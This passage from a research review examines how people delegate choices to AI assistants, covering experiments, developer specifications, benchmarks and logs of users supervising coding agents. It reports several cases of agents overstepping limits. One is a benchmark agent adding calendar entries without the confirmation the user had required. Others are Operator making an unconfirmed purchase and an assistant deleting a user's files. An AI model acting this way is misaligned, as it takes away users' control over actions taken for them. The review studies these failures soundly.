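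Vague claims are easier to believe because people can find something in their lives that fits them. Lee, Amores and colleagues point to the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. A statement like "You have a good grasp of your emotions" is hard to disprove. But a claim doesn't have to be vague to influence people. They also moved towards precise predictions, such as 4.5 out of 5, when their own impression of the episode was vague.

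This suggests that people resist a guess better when they already have a firm view, although none of these experiments measured how firm people's views were. The volunteers who saw their personality profiles may fit this pattern too, even though they had known themselves all their lives. Few people have a settled opinion of how they would score on a personality scale, just as few know whether a sitcom deserves three stars or three and a half.

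It is also unclear how much the stakes matter. Investment performance counted towards participants' pay, but they had finished the game before they saw the predictions. Nobody lost money by believing the mood meter or misjudging a joke. People with more to lose might examine a claim more carefully, but that helps only if they have something to check it against. The traveller would probably reject a claim that she likes middle seats, however confidently her assistant made it, but she might well agree that she doesn't mind a seven-hour stop, because she has never thought about it.

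## Experiments in which people let an AI agent choose for them

Believing a false claim about your own tastes does little harm until someone acts on it. In more recent experiments, people let AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, make decisions for them. Researchers compared what the agents did with what people wanted or expected.

### Learning from choices or from instructions

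Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about people from their past choices or from their instructions. They start with the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

Participants answered 13 questions, each a choice between two lotteries. An invented example is a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. They then wrote a prompt telling an agent, in their own words, how to choose for them. Later they answered 13 similar questions without knowing that the researchers would use these answers to score the agents.

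Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the later answers. The "choice agent" used the person's first 13 choices, and the "prompt agent" used the prompt the person had written. Participants had reason to take the task seriously because their bonus came from one randomly drawn lottery, which an agent had usually picked. Ellis and Huang analysed results from 267 people, after excluding 23 who had pasted text into their prompts and six whose prompts contained nothing useful.

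They scored each agent by its match rate on the later choices:

| What the prediction used | Average match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk-taking | 75% |

Knowing about the person therefore raised an agent's accuracy by at most 10 points over guessing without that knowledge. Two choices were enough to match the prompts, as long as they came from the harder questions. The averages include two easy questions on which nearly everyone agreed. The choice agent was right 99% of the time on those two and about 70% of the time on the other 11. Some of its errors may have occurred because people chose inconsistently, as the users in *DRACULA* did.

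The prompts did worse because people left things out. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for those Claude wrote from the same choices. Claude's prompts worked about as well as the choices themselves, so this kind of preference can be put into words, but it takes a good writer. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than people's own.

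The gap between the agents was larger for people whose choices were inconsistent with the standard theory of rational choice. For example, many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the preference should stay the same. Ellis and Huang tested each person for up to four such inconsistencies. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional inconsistency lowered the prompt agent's match rate by 4.1 points and the choice agent's by 2.6, so people with complicated preferences seem to find them especially hard to describe.

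A real assistant often has both a user's instructions and a record of past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time when running on Claude and 49% of the time on GPT-5.4. Two assistants with the same information about a traveller could therefore buy her different tickets.

### Whether people picked the agent that knew them better

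After writing their prompts, participants decided which of the two agents should choose for them. At the end of the experiment, they guessed how many questions each agent had got right, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Most participants (82%) had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But leaving out ties, only 56% had picked the agent that did better. If participants had picked at random, a result at least that far from 50% would occur about 13% of the time.

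People's beliefs about accuracy predicted which agent they relied on, but hardly predicted whether they relied on the better one. Those who picked the prompt agent thought it was better, although it was worse on average. The people who chose the choice agent correctly thought it was better on average, but greatly overestimated the difference.

The 82% is probably a little too high. People stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice. Anyone who expected a tie also counted as following their belief, whichever agent they picked.

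The 56%, on the other hand, may understate how well participants could tell which agent suited them. The agents disagreed on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three out of 13, so luck often decided which did better. If one agent suits a person better and has a 60% chance of being right on each question where the two disagree, it will come out ahead over three such questions only about 65% of the time. A participant who knew which agent suited her better would still have seemed wrong about a third of the time.

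Participants would have done at least as well by always picking the choice agent. It did better for 46% of them and worse for 28%, so this rule would have been right in 62% of the cases that weren't ties, compared with 56% for their own judgement. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that thinking about their own case helped them choose.

Participants made this decision without having seen either agent's predictions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues distinguish delegating a task to an AI without seeing its output from adopting a suggestion after seeing it. The traveller is delegating, so she has to decide whether to rely on the assistant by predicting how it will choose, rather than by judging a particular answer.

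### Expecting an AI to choose as oneself would

People may predict an AI's choices badly because they expect it to choose as they would, which is known as self-projection. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested this with 300 people in January 2025. Participants made nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user in the same nine problems and one new one. Predictions within 10% of the AI's average earned a bonus. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the problems show the pattern:

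| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction of the AI's choice | The AI's average choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of getting back 3 times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

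In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He, Shorrer and Xia call this anthropomorphic projection. They score predictions from 0, when they equal the average human choice, to 1, when they equal the AI's choice, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. But the score doesn't account for direction, so it makes the predictions for the 35% gamble look better than they were. The AI bet far less than people did in that gamble, while participants predicted that it would bet slightly more. They would have come closer by predicting the human average.

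People's predictions of the AI's choices also tracked their own choices. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Across the nine problems, predictions rose by 0.15 to 0.49 for each extra unit in a person's own choice. Everyone was predicting the same AI average, so differences in the AI's behavior cannot explain the differences in predictions.

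People who were generous in the other giving problems also predicted that the AI would be more generous in the new problem. They had not faced that problem themselves, so they were not just repeating answers they remembered. The amounts they had bet on gambles explained these predictions much less well.

People who used AI at least two days a week projected themselves onto it about as much as others did and predicted its choices no more accurately. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that frequent use lowers the typical projection figure of about 0.4 by as much as 0.16. In a later experiment, another 300 people predicted other people's choices instead and projected themselves to a similar extent. Self-projection onto AI may therefore extend a habit people already have when predicting each other.

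He, Shorrer and Xia expect self-projection to continue with models after GPT-4o, because it can arise whenever people with different preferences predict the same answer. They are less sure about anthropomorphic projection, since newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. Their caution seems right, because GPT-4o is now several generations old and participants' predictions were already closer to the choices of two smaller models than to GPT-4o's.

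The chatbot knew nothing about the person predicting its choices, whereas an assistant with a traveller's booking history should choose somewhat as she would, so some self-projection is justified. In their theory, He, Shorrer and Xia therefore count only the preferences that remain unknown to the AI after it has used all its information about the user. For example, the Lisbon traveller would be projecting if she assumed that the assistant shared her feelings about layovers. The experiment did not test what people expect of a personalised assistant.

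### What a wrong expectation costs

Horvitz's threshold is for an assistant deciding when to act on a guess, while a model by He, Shorrer and Xia covers the user's side of the decision. In their model, the best action for a user depends on her preference, which she knows, and on the situation, which she doesn't. In the traveller's case, the situation might be which flights are on offer, and her preference might be how much more she dislikes long stops than most people do.

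The loss from an action is the square of its distance from the best one. If the user's preference is a distance *d* from the average person's and the AI's bias is *b*, her options are:

- choose without looking into the situation, with an expected loss equal to the variance of the situations
- check the situation at a cost *c* and then choose perfectly, with a loss of *c*
- delegate to an AI that knows the situation but not her preference, with an expected loss of *b*² + *d*²

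The last formula assumes that the AI's bias averages out across problems or that the user's preference is exactly average. A user who misjudges the AI expects a different loss:

expected loss from delegating = (*r* × *b*)² + ((1 − *s*) × *d*)²

Here *r* is the share of the AI's bias that she anticipates, and *s* is her self-projection. If *s* is 0, she knows that the AI ignores her preference, and if *s* is 1, she believes that the AI shares it completely.

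Suppose the AI has no bias, her preference is 0.8 from the average, her self-projection is 0.5, the variance is 1 and checking costs 0.3. She expects the AI to move halfway from the average to her preference, for a loss of (0.5 × 0.8)² = 0.16. She delegates because this is less than the cost of checking and much less than the loss from choosing blindly. But the AI doesn't adjust for her preference, so she loses 0.8² = 0.64, more than twice the cost of checking. With no self-projection, she would have expected to lose 0.64 and would have checked.

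In this model, people with very unusual preferences can do better than people whose preferences are only fairly unusual. If checking carries a loss of 1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, a user 1.8 from the average expects a loss of 0.81 from delegating, so she delegates and loses 3.24. A user 2.2 from the average expects a loss of 1.21 from delegating. Her taste is so unusual that she can see the AI won't suit her, even with self-projection, so she makes a blind choice that suits her own preference and loses only 1.

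These examples assume that checking tells the user everything, but someone who struggles with fare rules may check and still be unsure. If checking removes only half her uncertainty, the check adds 0.3 to her loss and the remaining uncertainty adds an expected 0.5, for a total of 0.8. Delegating would then be better for the user whose preference is 0.8 from the average, since her loss would be only 0.64 even though the AI ignores her preference.

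*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* reaches a similar but more general conclusion. Delegating a particular kind of problem to a significantly misaligned agent can be rational if the agent is more accurate than the person or has options that the person lacks, but trusting it with every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment. The traveller could therefore have good reason to let an assistant search for flights but not to let it choose her flat.

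### How a better-aligned AI can leave a user worse off

People who underestimate an AI's bias can lose out when the bias shrinks. Suppose the user's preference is average, so only the AI's bias matters, and this bias is the same on every problem. She anticipates half of it, checking costs 0.95 and a blind choice loses 1. The developer then releases a version with a bias of 1.9 instead of 2.1:

| True bias | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | What she loses |
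| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | (0.5 × 2.1)² = 1.10 | Checks | 0.95 |
| 1.9 | (0.5 × 1.9)² = 0.90 | Delegates | 1.9² = 3.61 |

The new version is better, since delegating to the old one would have lost 4.41. But she stops checking because of the improvement, and her loss nearly quadruples. She starts delegating once the bias falls below about 1.95, although checking remains better until it falls below about 0.97. Further improvements would eventually leave her better off than at the start. A user who anticipated the whole bias would start delegating only below about 0.97, and no improvement would make her worse off.

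This possibility follows from the model, but nobody has measured it. Participants in the experiment predicted the AI's choices but never delegated to it. The user in the model also never learns from her losses. Someone who could see a loss of 3.61 would probably go back to checking, but the traveller sees only the flight she got. If GPT-4o's scores of 0.08 to 0.20 also applied to her assistant, she would anticipate much less than half its bias, and the range in which she delegates too early would be wider.

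To detect this effect, a developer would have to measure not only how well the new version chooses but also whether users check its choices less after the update.

### Letting people inspect an agent's plan

An agent could show people its plan so that they don't have to predict what it will do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six tasks, including a currency exchange, a return flight to Amsterdam and a trip to Japan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce the correct outcome.

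Being able to step in did not make people's trust more accurate. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, everyone saw three good plans and three flawed ones. On average, about 87% of people trusted a plan of either kind. All the plans had a clear structure and covered most of the request, so the flawed ones also looked plausible.

Some of the people who trusted flawed plans were right to expect a good outcome. The credit card payment plan did not meet the researchers' standard, but the agent working alone still paid the card correctly 78% of the time. The currency exchange plan was a clearer test because it always failed without editing. The agent skipped one of the two transactions, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted the plan.

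Errors can be hard to catch even when people have stated what they want, as the trip to Japan shows. The request listed dates, sights and a maximum hotel price. The plan was good, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. It got the trip right at most 6% of the time when people could not correct its actions, and 22% to 23% when they could. So most people who could have stopped the wrong itinerary let it through. In the group with no control over either stage, at least 57% trusted a wrong result. A conflict with an unstated preference, such as a dislike of long stops, would presumably be harder to notice.

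Editing also slightly lowered the quality of the plans on average. For the simplest errand, setting an alarm, the success rate was 89% to 95% when people could not edit the plan and 75% to 82% when they could. People who could step in also reported more mental effort and less confidence. Users can break a plan that was fine, and a simple calculation of when checking is worthwhile leaves out this risk.

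GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, so its error rates are weak evidence about today's agents. People's difficulty in spotting plausible mistakes is more likely to persist, because better models write more convincing plans. People may also get less practice at finding mistakes as they become rarer.

### When people let an assistant act

People seem to want more control when an AI would act than when it would only advise. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each of them. All three gave advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants said which adviser they would ask:

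| Adviser | Share of choices |
| --- | --- |
| Recommends the option the person's values favour, for reasons based on those values | 31% |
| Recommends the option the person's values favour, for reasons based on a competing value | 29% |
| Recommends the other option, for reasons based on the person's values | 40% |

The most popular adviser might, for example, tell someone devoted to family to take the promotion because the money would help the children. Its popularity suggests that people like to hear a case against their own view if it appeals to what they care about. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from a general questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do, so some may simply have chosen this adviser because it recommended what they actually wanted.

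Participants then considered new tasks and could turn down all three advisers. They did so 12% of the time when they would only consult an adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them. The 12% and 38% figures can be fairly compared because the consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27% is harder to interpret. No adviser was clearly the favourite for acting, even though one matched the person's values in both its recommendations and its reasons.

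In 62% of cases, people were willing to let an adviser act without seeing what it would do, knowing only its advice on eight other problems. These choices were hypothetical, and people may be more or less careful when an assistant could really send a message.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people did when they could delegate tasks. They had 73 students carry out 16 tasks in a website's management system, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty of the students could do each task by hand or ask an AI assistant in a chat window. The researchers told half of these 50 to use the assistant as much as possible.

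Students did not clearly use the assistant less for riskier tasks. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something, 0.39 when looking something up, 0.35 when creating something and 0.25 when updating something. Differences between people accounted for about half the variance in how much they used it. Some students who were told to rely on it hardly did. The assistant saved clicks but no measurable amount of time.

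The evidence that people differ is stronger than the evidence that they ignore risk. Deleting a record in a test system harms nobody, and the number of messages doesn't show how carefully someone used the assistant. The system opened the changed page after each successful action, so students could see the result at once. They had less reason to hold back than a traveller whose assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. But if users don't hold back on their own, a confirmation step for such purchases matters more.

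### Trust as a belief and trust as an attitude

Researchers use the word "trust" both for a belief about how accurate a system is and for a general attitude towards it. A traveller might feel warmly towards her assistant while believing that it gets layovers wrong half the time. Experiments on delegation suggest that the belief and the attitude have different effects.

Beliefs about accuracy are closely tied to what people choose to delegate. Most of Ellis and Huang's participants picked the agent they expected to do better. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the link between believed accuracy and delegation was strongest in the grammar task and weakest for questions about pictures, which people often delegated anyway. People with more general trust in automation also delegated more, while knowledge of AI made no reliable difference.

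He, Demartini and Gadiraju measured people's general tendency to trust machines and their trust in the agent at the end of the session. The two had a correlation of 0.70, but the true link may be weaker because both scores came from the same questionnaire. People with a greater tendency to trust machines were slightly worse at telling the agent's right results from its wrong ones (a correlation of −0.17), as were people with more experience of automatic assistants (−0.20).

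The negative correlations partly reflect how often this agent failed. Someone who trusts every result is right as often as the agent is, which was 52% of the time in this experiment. Participants judged the results correctly 64% of the time on average, so they had some ability to spot failures, which those who trusted everything did not use. If the agent had been right 95% of the time, people who trusted everything would also have judged 95% of the results correctly, without spotting any failures.

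Dizon and colleagues suggest that attitudes like these could explain the large differences between their students, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they did not measure trust. Some students may simply have preferred clicking to typing.

Beliefs about accuracy are more useful than attitudes for predicting appropriate reliance, because researchers can compare them with a match rate. The beliefs must be about the assistant's guesses, so researchers could ask the traveller how many of the next ten flights it picks will be ones she would have chosen herself.

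### Whether lotteries can stand in for tastes

Lotteries suit experiments because each option consists only of prizes and probabilities, and people can choose for real money in a few seconds. Flights differ in more ways, including price, stops and departure times. Ellis and Huang say that choices with more dimensions still need study and that it may be harder for agents to follow people's preferences when making them.

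An agent would probably learn less from past flight bookings than from past lottery choices. In the lottery experiment, the choice agent saw both the option a person picked and the one they turned down. A booking confirmation shows only the flight the traveller bought, not the alternatives or who set the budget. Two choices were enough to match a prompt in the laboratory, but an agent might need many more bookings to learn as much about a traveller.

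Instructions might work better for flights than for lotteries, because "No stops over two hours" is easier to write than a description of one's attitude to risk. It is still difficult to think of such a rule beforehand. An agent might therefore do better to use past choices to infer familiar preferences that are hard to describe, and to rely on instructions for firm limits.

The closest comparison outside lotteries is the email experiment by Lai and colleagues, in which a rule based on behaviour also beat one based on stated reasons by a few percentage points. But participants ranked a fixed list of reasons, so the experiment is a weak test of what people could say in their own words.

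Self-projection may also differ for tastes. Most people know that some passengers like the aisle and others the window, so they may be less likely to assume that an assistant shares their view. They probably know less about how much attitudes vary towards risk or long layovers. He, Shorrer and Xia studied only economic problems, and their results varied a good deal even among those.

People's difficulty in telling which agent would better match their choices seems the result most likely to carry over to booking travel. Ellis and Huang's participants had just made 13 choices and could review them while writing their prompts. A traveller relies on her memory of bookings from months ago and doesn't know which of them her assistant is using. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with flights. Participants would choose between pairs of flights, decide which agent should book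 for them, and then choose from a new set before seeing either agent's picks.

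## Tests of how well assistants infer preferences

Relying on an assistant's guesses is appropriate only if those guesses are right often enough. Developers have published rules on how their models should handle users' unstated wishes, and researchers have begun testing how well the models judge what users want from them.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a January 2026 document that the company uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes three layers of what a user wants. Immediate desires are the outcomes the user is asking for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Final goals are the reasons behind the request. Background desiderata are unstated standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to keep to the language already in use.

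The traveller's feelings about layovers belong to the third layer. A general question such as "anything else I should know?" might not reveal them, but a specific question about long layovers would.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests in the most plausible way, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. This works only if the model detects the ambiguity. The traveller nearly always bought the cheapest fare, so an assistant could follow the rule, detect no ambiguity and buy the ticket through Frankfurt.

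Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. This standard differs from appropriate reliance because it concerns whether depending on Claude is good for the person, not whether a particular output is right. Someone who has never noticed an assistant's mistakes might endorse relying on it.

OpenAI last updated its Model Spec, which contains its rules, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people prefer. For example, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual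 de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes new passages in which OpenAI objects both to a model that follows instructions only literally and to one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. For instance, a model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

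In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The user has never told the model about a peanut allergy, but an old order confirmation from a different restaurant mentions one. The model should find a restaurant, bring up the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking, since the note passes on private information.

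thezvi finds the example odd, because pad Thai normally comes with peanuts, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. The complaint is fair as far as layovers are concerned. An allergic reaction can be fatal and the user had reported the allergy in writing, so the model has good reason to ask. A long stop is merely unpleasant, and the traveller has never written anything about it.

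An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) may be more useful here. It gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the user's files when told to "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wanted the assistant to identify actions that depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. The choice of the Frankfurt ticket depends heavily on an assumption about layovers, so this test could have caught the mistake even though the past bookings all suggested the same preference. But nearly every booking depends on some assumption about the airline, airport or seat. The assistant would still have to decide which assumptions were doubtful and potentially harmful enough to ask about.

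Anthropic warns in the preface to its constitution that its models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 failure in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

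### A test item from start to finish

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test in which an AI agent helps a simulated user for seven to ten simulated days. Its ten scenarios cover areas such as research, shopping and business. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. The agent can prepare something without showing it, suggest it for review, or carry it out without further approval.

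One item, which the researchers adapted for a separate study with people, concerns a user who takes a language class after work. The agent can book 15-minute review sessions in the user's calendar and set reminders. On day 1, the user tells it to always get confirmation before doing either.

On day 2, the class app shows a new unit on ordering in a café. The agent finds a free slot the next evening, proposes a session at 20:00 with a reminder at 19:50, and says it hasn't changed anything yet. The user approves, and the agent adds exactly what it proposed. On day 3, the user repeats the instruction to ask first.

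On day 4, a new unit covers asking for directions. The agent again finds a free slot at a sensible time, but now it adds the session and reminder immediately and tells the user afterwards. Neither conflicts with anything in the calendar.

The work is equally good on days 2 and 4, so an agent would get credit for it both times. But Oh and colleagues also score whether the agent went as far as the user wanted and no further, and by that standard it passes only on day 2.

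This item is easy in one respect, because the agent only has to remember a rule that the user has stated twice. Other items in the test require the agent to infer needs from earlier interactions, or to recognise that a problem has already been solved and do nothing.

### How well models judge when to ask

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best of the nine models that Oh and colleagues tested. It went exactly as far as the user wanted 52.4% of the time, compared with 39% to 51% for the others. Even the best model was wrong nearly half the time, but the models had learned something about their users, since picking one of the three levels at random would match the user's preference only about a third of the time.

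The models are no longer the newest, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main results. Reasoning might not have helped much. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its work-quality score from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but its scores on the two trust measures, including the match with users' preferences, levelled off.

A match rate also gives equal weight to asking when the user would have let the agent act and acting when the user wanted to be asked. The first mistake wastes a few seconds, but the second might leave the user with an unwanted non-refundable ticket. Two agents could both score 50% even if one made only the first kind of mistake and the other made only the second.

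The researchers also gave each simulated user a definite preference for every task, but real people, like the sweater shoppers Saracay and colleagues studied, may have none until somebody asks. The scores therefore probably don't show how an agent would handle someone who hasn't decided what they want.

Agents that did better work were only slightly better at judging how much to do without asking. The correlation between the two scores was 0.34, so one accounted for about 12% of the variance in the other. The traveller therefore can't infer from good fares and correct dates that her assistant knows when to ask.

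AI judges seem to give too much weight to the quality of the work when estimating users' trust. Oh and colleagues had two other models rate how much the user would trust each agent, and these ratings correlated with the quality of the work at 0.70. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for seeming competent, although the model often went further than the user wanted or not far enough. Developers who rely on such judges could therefore miss a fault that users would mind.

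### How people react when an agent doesn't ask

Oh and colleagues showed week-long records like the language-class example to 30 students and professionals who were familiar with AI agents. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about how far to go. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started respecting them again.

In one sequence, the agent respected the user's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again. Participants' average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though they rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

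Participants were reading about someone else's assistant, so people might react differently to their own. Still, the results show that trust can be a poor guide to accuracy. The agent's work was correct throughout, but participants trusted it less because they could see that it had ignored the user's wishes. Conversely, the traveller could keep trusting her assistant if it asked politely before every purchase, even if it always guessed wrong about layovers.

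The timing of help also mattered. Participants accepted correct help 26.7% of the time if it competed with what the user was doing. They accepted it 97.8% of the time if the agent did the work while the user was away, even if the work needed correcting the next morning. When immediate help would have taken ten minutes to review and disrupted nobody, 64.4% still preferred to have it later.

These preferences suggest that assistants could bother users less by saving questions for when they are free. In one Proactivity-Gym example, an agent works out overnight how to rebook a flight, gets the user's approval in the morning and then books it. In Horvitz's terms, waiting makes a question less disruptive, so the assistant should ask over a wider range of probabilities that the user wants the action. But waiting costs the user money if the fare goes up overnight.

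### How people's inconsistency limits any score

Some researchers build AI models meant to choose or answer as a particular person would. They can test a model by comparing its choices with the person's own later choices, as Ellis and Huang did with the agents that matched 71% and 74% of people's lottery choices. The highest possible score depends on how consistent the person is.

Suppose someone chooses between the same two flights on two occasions and picks the one she really prefers with probability *q* each time. The two choices agree if she picks the preferred flight both times or the other one both times:

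agreement with herself = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

The best possible copy always predicts the flight she prefers, so it is right with probability *q*. In percentages, this gives:

| Chance that she picks the flight she prefers | How often her two choices agree | Highest possible match rate for a copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |

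A copy of a person can predict her choices better than her own earlier choices do, because the copy doesn't have to repeat her slips. So although GPT-5 nearly tied with users' own second choices in *DRACULA*, it may still have plenty of room to improve.

Dividing a copy's match rate by the person's self-agreement can also overstate how good the copy is. For someone in the 90% row, a copy with a 75% match rate scores 75 ÷ 82, or 91%. Dividing by the best possible copy's match rate instead gives 75 ÷ 90, or 83%.

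### Whether an assistant's confidence can guide checking

A user wouldn't have to check every booking if her assistant could tell her which of its guesses were unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues define two properties that its confidence would need. Calibration is how closely the assistant's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. They also use the Brier score, which combines the two. Their version is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

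Here are three imaginary assistants that each make 100 bookings, of which 74 suit the traveller. She has time to check the 50 bookings with the lowest confidence, or a random 50 if the confidence is always the same, and a check always reveals an error:

| Stated confidence | Calibration score | Brier score | Errors she finds, out of 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% for every booking | 0.77 | 0.75 | 13 on average |
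| 74% for every booking | 1.00 | 0.81 | 13 on average |
| 90% for 50 bookings (45 right), 58% for the other 50 (29 right) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 21 |

The second assistant is perfectly calibrated, which helps her decide whether to delegate at all, but she can't use its confidence to decide what to check. The third is far more useful for checking, although its Brier score is barely higher.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. They didn't test how well the models inferred users' preferences, so their results don't show whether an assistant that is 90% sure about a traveller's layover preference is right 90% of the time. Testing that would require asking the traveller to judge a sample of bookings, because she may keep some that the assistant got wrong.

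An easier test is to repeat a request and see whether the assistant makes the same choice. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If an assistant picked a different kind of flight each time it considered the Lisbon trip, it would have no firm basis for its guess and ought to ask. Picking the same flight every time would be weak evidence that the guess was right, because an assistant can repeat a wrong guess.

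### What an average hides about unusual tastes

An assistant can score well by learning what most people want. Suppose that 80 of 100 travellers prefer the cheapest ticket and 20 would pay more to fly direct. An assistant that always buys the cheapest ticket is right 80% of the time. A second assistant studies each traveller and is right 75% of the time in both groups. The first scores higher overall, but it is wrong for all 20 travellers who want to fly direct.

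Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate does not show whether an agent always fails on certain tasks or fails at random. When an assistant infers preferences, the predictable failures may all affect the same people.

The first assistant would also look well calibrated if it stated 80% confidence in every purchase. A traveller who prefers direct flights could match her trust to that figure and still rely on the assistant far too much, because its accuracy for her is zero. Developers could reduce this risk by reporting both average accuracy and how it varies between users, and by testing assistants separately on people whose choices differ from the majority's.

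## Records of how people supervise AI agents in use

Companies that run AI agents can log what their users approve, reject and interrupt. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, and record them doing their own work. The most detailed logs come from programming, where an agent edits files and runs commands on its user's computer.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In early 2026, its default was to ask the user to approve each action, but users could switch on automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February, compared users with different amounts of experience:

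| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn begins when Claude Code starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The rise in automatic approval looks like learned trust, since people who have seen the agent do well have less reason to check it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents it that way, although the study measured behaviour, not trust. Anthropic also thinks trust probably grew, but it explains the rises in automatic approval and interruptions together as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

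If the switch to automatic approval explained the whole rise in interruptions, new and experienced users would interrupt the same share of turns within each mode. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, those shares would have to be 1% under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. That gap seems too wide, so experienced users probably interrupt more within each mode as well. They may have become better at spotting trouble, or they may be giving the agent harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges.

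Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In others, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they supplied context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The difference is indeed small, at four extra interruptions per 100 turns, but it nearly doubles the rate.

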